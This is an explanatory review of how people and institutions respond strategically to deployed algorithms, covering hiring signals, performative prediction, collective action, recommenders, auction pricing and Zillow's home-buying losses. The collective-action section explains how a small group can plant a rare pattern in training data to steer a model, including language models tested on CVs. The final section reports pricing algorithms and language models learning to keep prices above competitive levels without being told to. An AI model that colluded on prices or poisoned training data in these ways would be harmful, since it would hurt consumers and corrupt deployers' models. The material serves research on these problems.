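Of the possible replacements for proposals as a signal, past work has the most direct evidence that employers use it. After the tool's launch, the link between a Freelancer.com worker's review ranking and getting an interview grew by about 5%, though the link with getting hired didn't change. The steady completion rate suggests that employers coped, but it is weak evidence that reviews replaced the information proposals used to provide. Reviews also can't help workers who have none. Qian and Yu describe a 2026 model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which firms that rely on experience reject promising beginners, and a fairly cheap extra test gives those beginners another chance.

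Employers could ask applicants to disclose AI use. The recruiter experiment suggests that good writers would benefit, but recruiters in that experiment received accurate information about who had used AI. Real applicants could lie, and recruiters who do no better than guessing would not catch them.

A recommendation may remain a more reliable signal. A Wharton professor argues in Knowledge at Wharton that people who vouch for a candidate risk their own reputation, whether or not AI writes the letter. This fits Spence's theory, since praising a weak candidate puts the recommender's reputation at greater risk than praising a strong one. However, the argument is not backed by measurements, and relying on recommendations favours applicants who know the right people.

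Interviews are harder to fake than letters but take up staff time. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a study of 70,000 applicants in which interviews by an AI voice agent led to 12% more job offers and 18% more job starts than interviews by human recruiters. This is encouraging for employers who want to interview at scale at a lower cost. It doesn't show how well interviews replace written applications, or how well they would work once applicants have AI help during the call.

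Employers can also watch people work. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests for valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. Neither study of Freelancer.com tested these methods.

Vaccari gives a theoretical reason to be careful with half measures. In the model, employers can run supervised work trials only up to a limited length. Somewhat longer trials can leave them knowing less, because the company selling writing help may switch from serving strong workers to serving weak ones who want to blend in. Once trials are long enough to deter weak workers on their own, strong workers no longer need polished writing to stand out.

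## Retraining on behaviour the model has changed

An employer can retrain an out-of-date screening model on recent applications, but recent applicants wrote for the current model, and future applicants will write for the retrained one. Whether retraining ever catches up with applicants depends on how strongly they respond to each new model, and a model that has caught up may still be poor.

### A model that changes its own data

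In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described this problem in general terms. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the data later given to the model. This can happen because people game the model or because of what the deployer does with the prediction. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol.

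Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on one fixed body of data. In performative prediction, every model has its own data:

performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), z is a case with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears once θ is in use. Strategic classification is the special case in which people change their features in response to θ but their true labels stay the same. A deployer rarely knows D in full, because it sees data only under the models it has used.

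The usual remedy is to retrain, which Perdomo and colleagues write as a repeated step:

next θ = the θ′ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ′) over cases z drawn from D(current θ)

If this step returns the model already in use, that model is performatively stable, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit.
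- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger γ means a steeper-sided bowl, with a more sharply defined lowest point.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value.

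When people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining can keep cycling. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers believe it. If the app predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. After retraining on that day's data, the app predicts a clear road, everyone takes it, and the road jams. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example in which no stable model exists. Always predicting a 50% chance of a jam gives the lowest squared error. They also show that if the loss has no curvature, retraining can swing between two extremes however weakly people respond.

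One simulation of a lender used records of 18,357 borrowers, who could change three of their ten features, including the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. It also settled in some cases that did not meet the condition that guarantees it will, so retraining may still settle for a deployer who fails that condition.

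Later research extended the guarantee to more cases. A neural network's loss is usually not bowl-shaped in its parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines how the data changes in terms of the model's predictions. Predictions are closer to what people react to, since two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. They prove that this converges for a broader class of problems, and it also converged faster in their tests. Both methods are designed to reach a stable model, which may not be the most accurate one.

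### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is the model's error after people and institutions have responded to it. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how optimality differs from stability, and the same arithmetic applies to a lender.

Suppose that 70% of borrowers in a risky group and 30% in a safe group default when everyone pays the same interest rate. The lender then starts charging more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default. For every five percentage points a prediction is above 50%, the higher interest adds one point to actual defaults, and for every five points below 50%, the lower interest removes one. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% for the risky group, but 74% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and it eventually settles at 75%.

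| Model | Prediction for risky group | Actual defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true. The optimal model exaggerates, yet its error is lower because exaggerating pushes more risky borrowers into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. It is optimal only by the error measure the deployer chose, and may not be better for borrowers or even for the lender's profits.

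Stronger responses make this worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. In the lending example, suppose two neighbourhoods are identical, with a default rate of 50%, and each five-point rise in the predicted rate now adds three points to the actual rate. Retraining leads the lender to predict 50% for both neighbourhoods, with an error of 0.25. No pair of predictions equally far above and below 50% has a higher error. If the lender instead predicts that everyone in one neighbourhood will default and nobody in the other will, the actual rates become 80% and 20% and the error falls to 0.2, though few people would want a lender to minimise its error this way.

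Both problems occur in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient's death confirms the prediction, and retraining on that record reinforces it. By contrast, when a model predicts a high risk of readmission to hospital, the patient gets follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital, so the prediction looks wrong. A hospital that retrains the model without recording who received follow-up care could conclude that these patients are low-risk and stop offering them that care.

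If people respond only mildly to the model (small ε) and the loss is strongly curved (large γ), the choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters less. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models can then differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. This result often doesn't cover decisions to accept or reject people, because the number of mistakes jumps instead of changing smoothly.

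### Where retraining stops

The score example, in which people at 0.5 or above are qualified and nobody raises a score by more than 0.25, has a much larger gap between stable and optimal. If the deployer starts with a threshold of 0.5, some unqualified people will raise their scores to exactly 0.5. On the resulting records, the best threshold is just above 0.5, which would reject this group and still accept everyone above it. The deployer therefore raises the threshold slightly, people respond again, and the process repeats.

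| Threshold | Unqualified people bunched at it | Qualified people bunched at it | What the records favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% of applicants | 0% | Raise it |
| 0.55 | 20% | 5% | Raise it |
| 0.6 | 15% | 10% | Raise it |
| 0.625 | 12.5% | 12.5% | No change |
| 0.75 | 0% | 25% | No change |

The process stops near 0.625, where half the people bunched at the threshold are qualified, so rejecting them all would cause as many errors as it fixed. The deployer still wrongly accepts 12.5% of applicants, although a threshold of 0.75 would make no mistakes. Every threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 is stable if the deployer changes its rule only when another does better on its records. Retraining that starts from a lower threshold stops at the bottom of this range, where the rule makes the most mistakes.

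A deployer can find a better threshold by comparing error rates after people have had time to respond. If it tries 0.65, even though that looks worse in its records, the share wrongly accepted falls to 10%, and each further step up to 0.75 reduces it again. This takes a deliberate experiment, and the higher threshold leaves some qualified applicants worse off while it runs. The deployer can instead allow for people's response from the start, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya.

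### The slower side leads

The threshold example assumes that applicants finish responding before the deployer retrains, but many online platforms retrain faster than that. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the relative speed of the two sides determines who moves first in the game.

Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week. If a spam filter stays in place for months, they can look for whatever gets past it, so the deployer leads and the spammers follow. If the filter retrains every few hours, a message that exploits the current filter will soon stop working. The spammers then do better to choose messages based on how the filter will change in response, which makes them the leaders. Ride-sharing drivers have done this too. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson in which drivers switched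 off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back online.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that a deployer and the people responding to its model can both do better when the deployer follows rather than leads. In one example, people can shift a feature by up to 2, and the feature's correct weight is 1. A deployer who leads expects the full shift and cuts the weight to 0.2, so people gain 0.4 from shifting. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because going further would make the deployer cut the weight more. The deployer then sets the weight at 0.5, so people gain 0.5 and the deployer's avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

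That example depends on everyone shifting by the same amount and on an odd restriction that the deployer's formula has no fixed term to subtract the shift. With a fixed term, the deployer's loss would be the same whoever led. A second result, for logistic regression (a standard method for yes-or-no predictions), is more convincing. In that case only unqualified people shift, which makes them harder to tell apart from qualified ones. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off when people lead. In their simulations, both sides gained from this when half or fewer of the people were qualified and large shifts were possible. When 90% were qualified, or shifts were small, who led made no difference.

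In the model, the whole population also chooses one shift together. A single spammer has little reason to hold back, since one sender's emails barely affect the filter. People have to act as a group, as the drivers did, to benefit from leading.

### Groups that write the training data

In algorithmic collective action, users agree to change their data so that a model trained on it behaves as they want. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* that groups making up an "exceedingly small" fraction of users can have significant control over a platform's model. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, success grows rapidly with the share of workers who take part, and experiments with language models on freelancers' CVs confirmed this prediction.

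A small group can influence what a model learns if it chooses a pattern that hardly anyone else uses. Suppose a platform's model learns to sort CVs by skill, and 1% of freelancers add an unusual symbol to their CVs and list themselves as data analysts. If only one in 10,000 of the other CVs contains the symbol, about 99% of the CVs that contain it come from the group. A model trained on all the CVs will learn that the symbol means "data analyst", and members can use it later to appear in searches for analysts.

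The same group would fail with a common word. If half of all other CVs contain the word and carry a different label, the group is outnumbered unless it makes up more than a third of all users. To remove an association that the model has already learned, a group also has to outweigh everyone whose data support that association. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates the success two groups are guaranteed when each tries to remove an association. With 200,000 users, a group with at least half of the two groups' combined members was guaranteed more than 98% success, but the two groups together made up between 60% and 90% of all users. Since these figures are guarantees, smaller groups might succeed too.

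A group also has to know what to change. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows that members can pool their data to choose a strategy and calculate a minimum success in advance, without access to the platform's model. Rival groups complicate the calculation. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) leaves open how the share needed for success changes when several groups act at once.

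The size of a group is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A sudden rise in a rare pattern among users with the same label is worth investigating, even if it affects only 1% of the data. It is less clear how the deployer should respond, because workers may be correcting a model that misjudges them.

### Listeners who train their own recommender

A recommender system learns each user's tastes largely from that user's own behaviour, so one person can shape their recommendations without coordinating with others. Someone who enjoys an occasional pop song may skip it for fear that the system will then recommend nothing but pop.

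Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model this as a repeated game. A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable now, while a strategic user also considers what the platform will recommend later. They prove that strategic users can help a platform as long as its algorithm stays the same. For example, the listener who skips the pop song makes up for the algorithm's tendency to overreact.

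The harm comes when the platform uses the data to evaluate a different algorithm. The listener appears in the data to dislike pop, so a new algorithm that plays one pop song an hour looks like a mistake, even though the listener would welcome it. In the model, the platform's estimate of how well a new algorithm would perform can be wrong by any amount. Giving the platform a richer model of its users can even lower its payoff, because users adapt to that model as well. Neither problem arises with naive users.

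When users change their behaviour to influence an algorithm, platforms often switch to using behaviour that users are not yet controlling, such as how long they pause on a post. Users then find out and start controlling that too. Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reason to strategise, for example by letting people choose among several algorithms or give direct feedback. Their proofs assume that users fully understand the algorithm, but few users do.

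To test whether people behave this way, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom they included in the analysis. Everyone listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second group. Since the songs came from the same random pool, the difference must come from what people believed about the algorithm.

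The researchers checked whether participants were only doing what they thought was expected of them. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that people were also trying to improve their own recommendations. Nearly half of participants said they did similar things on real platforms, such as using private browsing or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

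This short laboratory experiment did not measure how much worse a recommender becomes when it learns from such data. But it suggests that if a platform announces that likes now count for more, a jump in likes is weak evidence that people enjoy the content more.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers users who choose deliberately whether to start something but stay on impulse. Suppose someone wants calm music at work but keeps getting recommended a favourite singer. They play calm music for 20 minutes at a time and the singer for 60. A platform that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer unless the user turns the singer down more than two times out of three. This is worthwhile only for users who care enough about later recommendations, and the rest end up with what suits the platform. Shirali proves that a signal that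 takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes it much easier for users to steer the recommender. A "not interested" button may therefore give a platform better data than skips do.

### Do stronger optimisers undermine themselves faster?

In June 2026, Trivedi and colleagues argued that the whole practice of training a system on fixed data and testing it on more of the same leaves a "train-test-deploy gap":

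gap = performance on historical data − performance once others have responded

They call optimisation that ignores these responses self-undermining. They claim that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster people, institutions and other algorithms adapt and destroy those patterns, so more capable systems face stronger reactions.

The score example allows a partial test. A stronger optimiser, in their sense, gets closer to 0.5, the threshold that best fits past data.

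| Threshold | Mistakes on past data | Mistakes after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 removes all mistakes on past data but raises the later error from 15% to 25%. This meets Trivedi and colleagues' formal definition of self-undermining, which requires that a small change that improves performance on past data makes performance after deployment worse. But raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 improves both, as does lowering it from 0.8 to 0.75. Only between 0.5 and 0.75 does improving performance on past data make later performance worse. The gap between error in use and error in testing can also be negative, since a threshold of 0.75 does far worse in testing than in use.

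The example doesn't make people respond faster to a better-fitting rule, since a quarter of applicants raise their scores at every threshold in the table. The formal argument by Trivedi and colleagues doesn't establish anything about speed either, because their definition compares only the directions in which performance changes. Their proof that self-undermining occurs assumes that other people's responses are large and harm the deployer. Those assumptions are reasonable for spam but not for a case like the image generator studied by Jahani and colleagues, where users' adaptation improved the results.

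Retraining quickly can benefit the deployer. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI systems can change within days, while institutions take months or years. Zrnic and colleagues' reasoning implies that this difference would make people the leaders, and that in some settings both sides would then do better.

One objection to the claim is that a more capable system could predict how people will respond. Trivedi and colleagues reply that predictions change what they predict, and that modelling someone who is modelling you leads to an endless regress. They point to financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. The reply is strongest when several learning systems keep adapting to one another. It is weaker for a lender that publishes a rule and keeps it fixed, because the lender then has only to predict how applicants will respond to that rule.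 In the score example, a system that predicted this response would choose 0.75.

Trivedi and colleagues also collect evidence from everyday technology for the milder claim that deployed systems change the people they serve. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps. Predictive text leads people to use the suggested phrases and a narrower vocabulary, and later systems may train on that text. Car insurers that set premiums by monitoring driving can change how people drive, and the change may be an improvement rather than gaming.

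None of these examples compares a weaker optimiser with a stronger one, and the cryptocurrency example fits the claim about speed poorly. Automated traders have a strong incentive to exploit price differences between exchanges, yet researchers found that large differences often lasted for days. A direct test would randomly assign similar groups of users a weaker or a stronger model and record how long each model stayed accurate.

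## Buyers and sellers who exploit a pricing algorithm

Ride-sharing drivers had to act together to push up fares, but a customer who buys from the same seller thousands of times can shift an algorithm's prices alone. Online advertisers can do this. When someone opens a web page, an automated exchange auctions the advertising space, and one advertiser may buy thousands of these spaces a day. Many of the auctions attract a single bidder, so the seller's income depends on the reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. Software often sets that price from past bids.

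Suppose a seller offers a buyer one unit in each of 100 rounds. The buyer values every unit at 1, but the seller doesn't know that. The price starts at 1, falls by 10% after each refusal and stays the same after each purchase. A truthful buyer, meaning one who accepts any price up to the unit's value, pays 1 every time, and the seller earns 100. A patient buyer refuses the first 20 offers, which brings the price down to about 0.12, and then buys the other 80 units. The seller then earns only about 10, and the buyer's total surplus (value minus price) is about 70 instead of 0.

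### Strategic regret

The seller would not see the loss in its records, because the recorded customer never pays more than 0.12, and 0.12 is the best price to charge such a customer. The algorithm has done well by the standard of external regret, which takes people's recorded behaviour as given. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) points out that the lower an algorithm's regret of this kind, the sooner it arrives at the price the buyer wants.

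They propose measuring strategic regret instead, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer:

strategic regret = T × p* × Pr(v ≥ p*) − expected revenue

Here T is the number of rounds, v is the buyer's value for a unit, and p* is the price a seller would choose if it knew how v varied. In the example, p* is 1, so strategic regret is about 90.

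How much a buyer can gain by refusing depends on its patience. Amin and colleagues measure patience by the buyer's horizon, T_γ, the sum of the weights the buyer gives to the rounds. A buyer who cares equally about all 100 rounds has a horizon of 100. A buyer who weights each round 20% less than the one before has a horizon of about 5, however long trading continues. Advertisers are often impatient, since an advertisement for a new film is almost worthless long after the release.

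### Two algorithms that make lying expensive

The pricing rule in the example is a version of Monotone, an algorithm by Amin and colleagues for selling to a buyer whose value for the good never changes. Each refusal lowers the price only a little, so a buyer must give up many purchases to get a large discount. The table shows the results over 100 rounds when the buyer refuses about as often as would maximize its own gain.

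| Price cut after a refusal | Buyer's horizon | Refusals | Price then paid | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 0.66 | 63 |
| 1% | 100 | 44 | 0.64 | 36 |
| 1% | 5 | 4 | 0.96 | 92 |

Smaller cuts protect the seller from a buyer who is pretending, but they delay sales to a buyer who really can't pay much. With 1% cuts, someone who values a unit at 0.3 would not see an acceptable price within 100 rounds. Amin and colleagues therefore make the cuts smaller as the number of rounds grows, from about 9% for 100 rounds to 1% for 10,000. Strategic regret then grows no faster than T_γ√T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero if the buyer's horizon is short enough.

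Their other algorithm, Phased, allows the buyer's value to vary from round to round. It tries each price on a list for a fixed number of rounds, charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase, and then starts again with a phase twice as long. The buyer has no reason to lie while the seller is charging the chosen price, because those decisions don't affect later prices. Lying during the trial rounds can affect them, but the buyer has to turn down good deals to do it.

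Suppose that in a phase of 100 rounds, a seller tries a price of 0.2 and then a price of 0.8, for ten rounds each, and the buyer values every unit at 1. To make 0.2 look more profitable, the buyer has to refuse at least eight of the ten offers at 0.8. Refusing eight loses the buyer 1.6 in surplus but saves it 48 over the remaining 80 rounds, because the seller then charges 0.2 instead of 0.8. A patient buyer will therefore lie. A buyer with a horizon of 5 does better to answer truthfully, because it discounts later savings heavily. When the 0.8 trial begins, those savings are worth only 0.32 to it, less than the 0.53 it would lose by refusing. Longer trials would also deter buyers who are more patient, but they leave the seller fewer rounds to use what it has learned.

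### Buyers as patient as the seller

No pricing algorithm is guaranteed to learn well from a buyer who is as patient as the seller. Amin and colleagues prove that, for values between 0 and 1, every algorithm has strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. If that buyer cares about later rounds as much as the seller does, T_γ equals T, so the average regret per round is at least one twelfth.

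The proof relies on the buyer's ability to imitate a buyer with any other value. Choosing whom to imitate is like choosing one deal from a list before trading starts, so for a patient buyer the whole series of rounds amounts to a single large sale. In a single sale, a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value can't collect nearly all of it from every possible buyer. The seller can still learn the value, for example by setting every price at random, which gives the buyer no reason to lie. But the seller can't profit from what it learns, because the buyer will respond differently once those responses affect prices.

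With impatient buyers, later research has come close to this limit. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) reviews algorithms for selling to one buyer with a fixed value. Their regret grows only as log log T, which is below 5 even after a million rounds. They repeat a refused price several times, so a buyer who pretends that the price is too high misses several purchases. Drutsa extends the result to several bidders by having the seller negotiate with one at a time and quote the others a prohibitive price. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) removes the log log T term by having the seller offer a choice of contracts instead of a single price. Regret is then proportional to the buyer's horizon, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

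*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the theoretical losses of sellers who set prices using five features. If a seller treats strategic buyers' responses as truthful, collecting more data never reduces the average loss. If the seller corrects for the buyers' strategy, the total loss over 10,000 sales falls to about 500, ignoring constants.

### Limiting one buyer's influence

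A buyer who supplies only a small part of the data has less to gain from lying, provided the seller's algorithm doesn't react strongly to any single bid. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) uses this idea to design pricing. It notes that a common method, charging whatever price would have earned the most from past bids, fails badly because the first bid alone determines the second price, and a bidder who would have lost anyway loses nothing by bidding even lower.

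Their algorithm occasionally sets the price at random, so a buyer who bids far below what the item is worth to them risks missing a worthwhile purchase. Suppose it does this 5% of the time, drawing prices uniformly between 0 and 1. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 and bids 0.7 loses 0.00025 on average, while one who bids 0.3 loses 25 times as much. In the other rounds, the algorithm adds noise to its running record of past bids, which limits how much one bid can change later prices. The technique comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a group while revealing little about any member. Buyers may still bid slightly less than the item is worth to them, but this does the seller little harm.

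Huang and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4) if bidders are impatient or if no bidder takes part in a large share of the rounds. They also assume that bidders don't see one another's bids and results. Few sellers that make most of their sales to a handful of large customers could rely on this result.

When several buyers compete, the seller can keep a buyer's own bids from affecting its later prices. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020) sets each buyer's reserve price using only the other buyers' bids. This removes the reason to bid low but creates a reason to bid too high, since a buyer could raise its rivals' reserve prices and exclude them from later auctions. The paper's mechanism therefore sells only to the highest bidder, and leaves the item unsold if that bidder doesn't meet its own reserve price, so that excluding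 a rival brings no benefit.

The method suits buyers who value the items similarly. If one buyer values them much more than the others do, the others' low bids give that buyer a low reserve price. With only one buyer, there are no other bids from which to set a reserve price. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) studies many buyers and prices that depend on features of each sale. It defines strategic regret by the worst outcome that could arise when every buyer is best responding to the others. It proves that no fast algorithm can drive this regret to zero in general, so it gives an approximation instead.

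The damage also depends on how much manipulation the other side can carry out. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a general incentive problem in which one side learns about the other from its actions. Once the possible manipulation exceeds a low level, the learner's unavoidable regret grows in proportion to it. The paper also gives an example in which a little manipulation helps the learner, because it happens to offset a bias in the learner's estimates.

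### What advertisers have done

Advertisers began using software to exploit auction rules long before these algorithms existed. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2006) examined bids from 2002 and 2003 for 1,000 search keywords on Overture, an early seller of search advertising. Winners paid what they bid and could change their bids at any time. Two advertisers' programs would outbid each other by a cent until one reached its limit and dropped to a much lower bid. The other then dropped to a cent above that, and they started outbidding each other again.

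Edelman and Ostrovsky estimate that an auction designed to encourage truthful bids would have raised revenue by at least 7% on keywords with ten or more bidders. But across all keywords, their estimate of its revenue is about a third lower than what Overture earned. Both estimates are lower bounds on revenue under the new design, because Edelman and Ostrovsky infer what a click was worth to an advertiser from its highest bid that week. The study shows that buyers respond quickly to a pricing rule, but Overture wasn't learning its prices from their bids.

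*Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sets reserve prices on Yahoo's sites while allowing for how bidders will react. Large buyers' contracts typically forbid exchanges to use bids from the same day to set reserve prices, or to give those buyers different reserve prices from other bidders of the same type. Much like the theoretical remedies, these terms delay and weaken a bid's effect on the price the bidder later faces. But here the buyers demanded them, presumably to avoid paying more after revealing a high value.

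Even under these restrictions, Yahoo's new system raised annual revenue by an estimated 1.3% for display advertising and 2.5% for video, compared with setting reserve prices by hand. Buyers in these auctions pay what they bid, so they try to bid just enough to win. If a buyer values an ad space at $3 but bids $2, a reserve price of $2.50 gives it a reason to bid more.

Other field experiments also found bids rising with the reserve price. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports that reserve prices increased a major publisher's revenue by 35% over having none. An earlier draft of that study, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets* (Choi and Mela, 2018), attributes the higher bids to advertisers' need to reach a minimum number of people. A buyer with a quota to fill can't easily refuse 20 offers to bring the price down. Neither field study shows what happens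 when buyers know that low bids today will mean low prices next month.

Google's Reserve Price Optimization program linked the prices a buyer faced to that buyer's past bids, according to an exhibit from the Justice Department's antitrust case. In the exhibit's illustration, the publisher asks for only $1, but an advertiser with an average past bid of $3 faces a reserve price of $2, and one with an average of $2 faces $1.50. An advertiser who understood this would have a reason to bid less. The exhibit describes how the program raised prices but doesn't show whether advertisers lowered their bids in response. In *SkinnySchool LLC et al v. Google LLC* (2024), a federal court in New York dismissed claims about the program in related private lawsuits.

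Short trials are a poor guide to how buyers and sellers will respond to a pricing algorithm. UCLA Anderson Review describes tests of "soft floors", which make a winner with a low bid pay that bid instead of the runner-up's. The auctioneer's profits rose sharply in the short run, but the gain depended on bidders not changing how they bid. Similarly, when advertising exchanges switched to making winners pay their own bids, prices jumped and then fell back as bidders learned to bid less.

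### Offers that only some owners accept

A company that buys at prices set by an algorithm can lose money even if the algorithm never learns from its customers and each customer trades only once. Suppose a company uses a model to make cash offers for homes. The model's errors are −$30,000, $0 and +$30,000 with equal chance, so its offers are right on average. But owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers at or above that amount. The company therefore never buys the homes it has undervalued. It pays the right price for half of the homes it buys and $30,000 too much for the other half, so it overpays by $15,000 on average.

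Economists call this adverse selection. The company gets a worse mix of deals than it offered because the people deciding whether to accept know something it doesn't. Nobody has to lie or change a feature, and testing the model on a random sample of homes would reveal no bias.

Lowering every offer by $15,000 does not solve the problem. Owners would now refuse the offers that used to be exactly right, and the company would buy only the homes it had overvalued by $30,000, still paying $15,000 too much for each. To make money, it needs owners who will accept less in return for a quick and certain sale. If they will accept up to $20,000 less than their home's worth, the results per 100 offers, before other costs, are:

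| Cut to every offer | Homes bought | Average gain per home | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | −$15,000 | −$1.0 million |
| $20,000 | 67 | $5,000 | $0.33 million |
| $50,000 | 33 | $20,000 | $0.67 million |

A company that makes the most cautious offers buys half as many homes but earns twice as much from them. A company under pressure to grow will be tempted to make higher offers, which leave it little room for further errors.

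### Why Zillow stopped buying homes

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes from owners in 2018, planning to make light repairs and resell them. In February 2021 it started using its automated valuation, the Zestimate, as an initial cash offer for some homes. That November it announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back.

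Adverse selection probably contributed. Zillow put the median error of its valuations at about 7% for homes not on the market, which is $28,000 on a $400,000 home, so the errors in the example are realistic. Owners also know about problems such as noisy neighbours and damp basements, but Zillow inspected homes before completing a purchase, which would have uncovered some of them.

Zillow blamed its inability to forecast prices several months ahead, and the timing of the losses supports this. The company said its return on the homes it sold went from a gain of nearly 6% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Owners' private knowledge about their homes would cause a fairly steady loss. A housing market that rose faster than expected and then slowed better explains such a large swing within six months.

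Zillow's push for growth made the losses larger. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, up from 3,805 in the second, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had raised its offers that year to buy more. By October it had stopped signing new contracts because it couldn't renovate and resell homes quickly enough, and each extra month it held a home exposed it to further changes in the market.

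These causes can reinforce one another. In the original example, suppose the market slows and the model's forecasts become $30,000 too high for every home. All owners accept, including those whose homes the model used to undervalue, and the company overpays by an average of $30,000. Its loss per 100 offers triples from $1 million to $3 million. If forecasts are $30,000 too low, only a third of owners accept. The company can therefore lose money even if its forecasts are right on average over several years, because it buys most homes when its offers are too high.

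Zillow's main rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, dealt with similar owners and kept buying, so adverse selection alone can't explain why Zillow stopped buying homes in 2021. Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022 as the market turned, which is further evidence that the business depended heavily on market forecasts. A company could measure adverse selection separately from forecast error by tracking the homes whose owners rejected its offers. If those homes later sell for more than the model predicted, and the homes the company bought in the same month sell for less, owners are acting on something the model missed. If both groups sell for less, the forecast was wrong.

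### Competitors' algorithms

Rival sellers also respond to a pricing algorithm, and often use algorithms of their own. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Each seller's profit depends on both prices:

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3.75 | 5 | 28.1 |

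At the competitive price of 3.33, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. Both would earn more at 5, but each could earn even more by undercutting the other. If the rival immediately drops to 3.33, two rounds at that price cancel the gain from one round of undercutting. Prices can therefore stay above the competitive level if each seller expects the other to respond fast enough.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that simple algorithms can reach such an outcome by trial and error. The simulated sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full coordination would have brought. When the researchers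 forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices within several rounds.

The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far longer than most real sellers could wait. Language models may not need that long, because they are already trained when they enter a market. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models also set prices above the competitive level.

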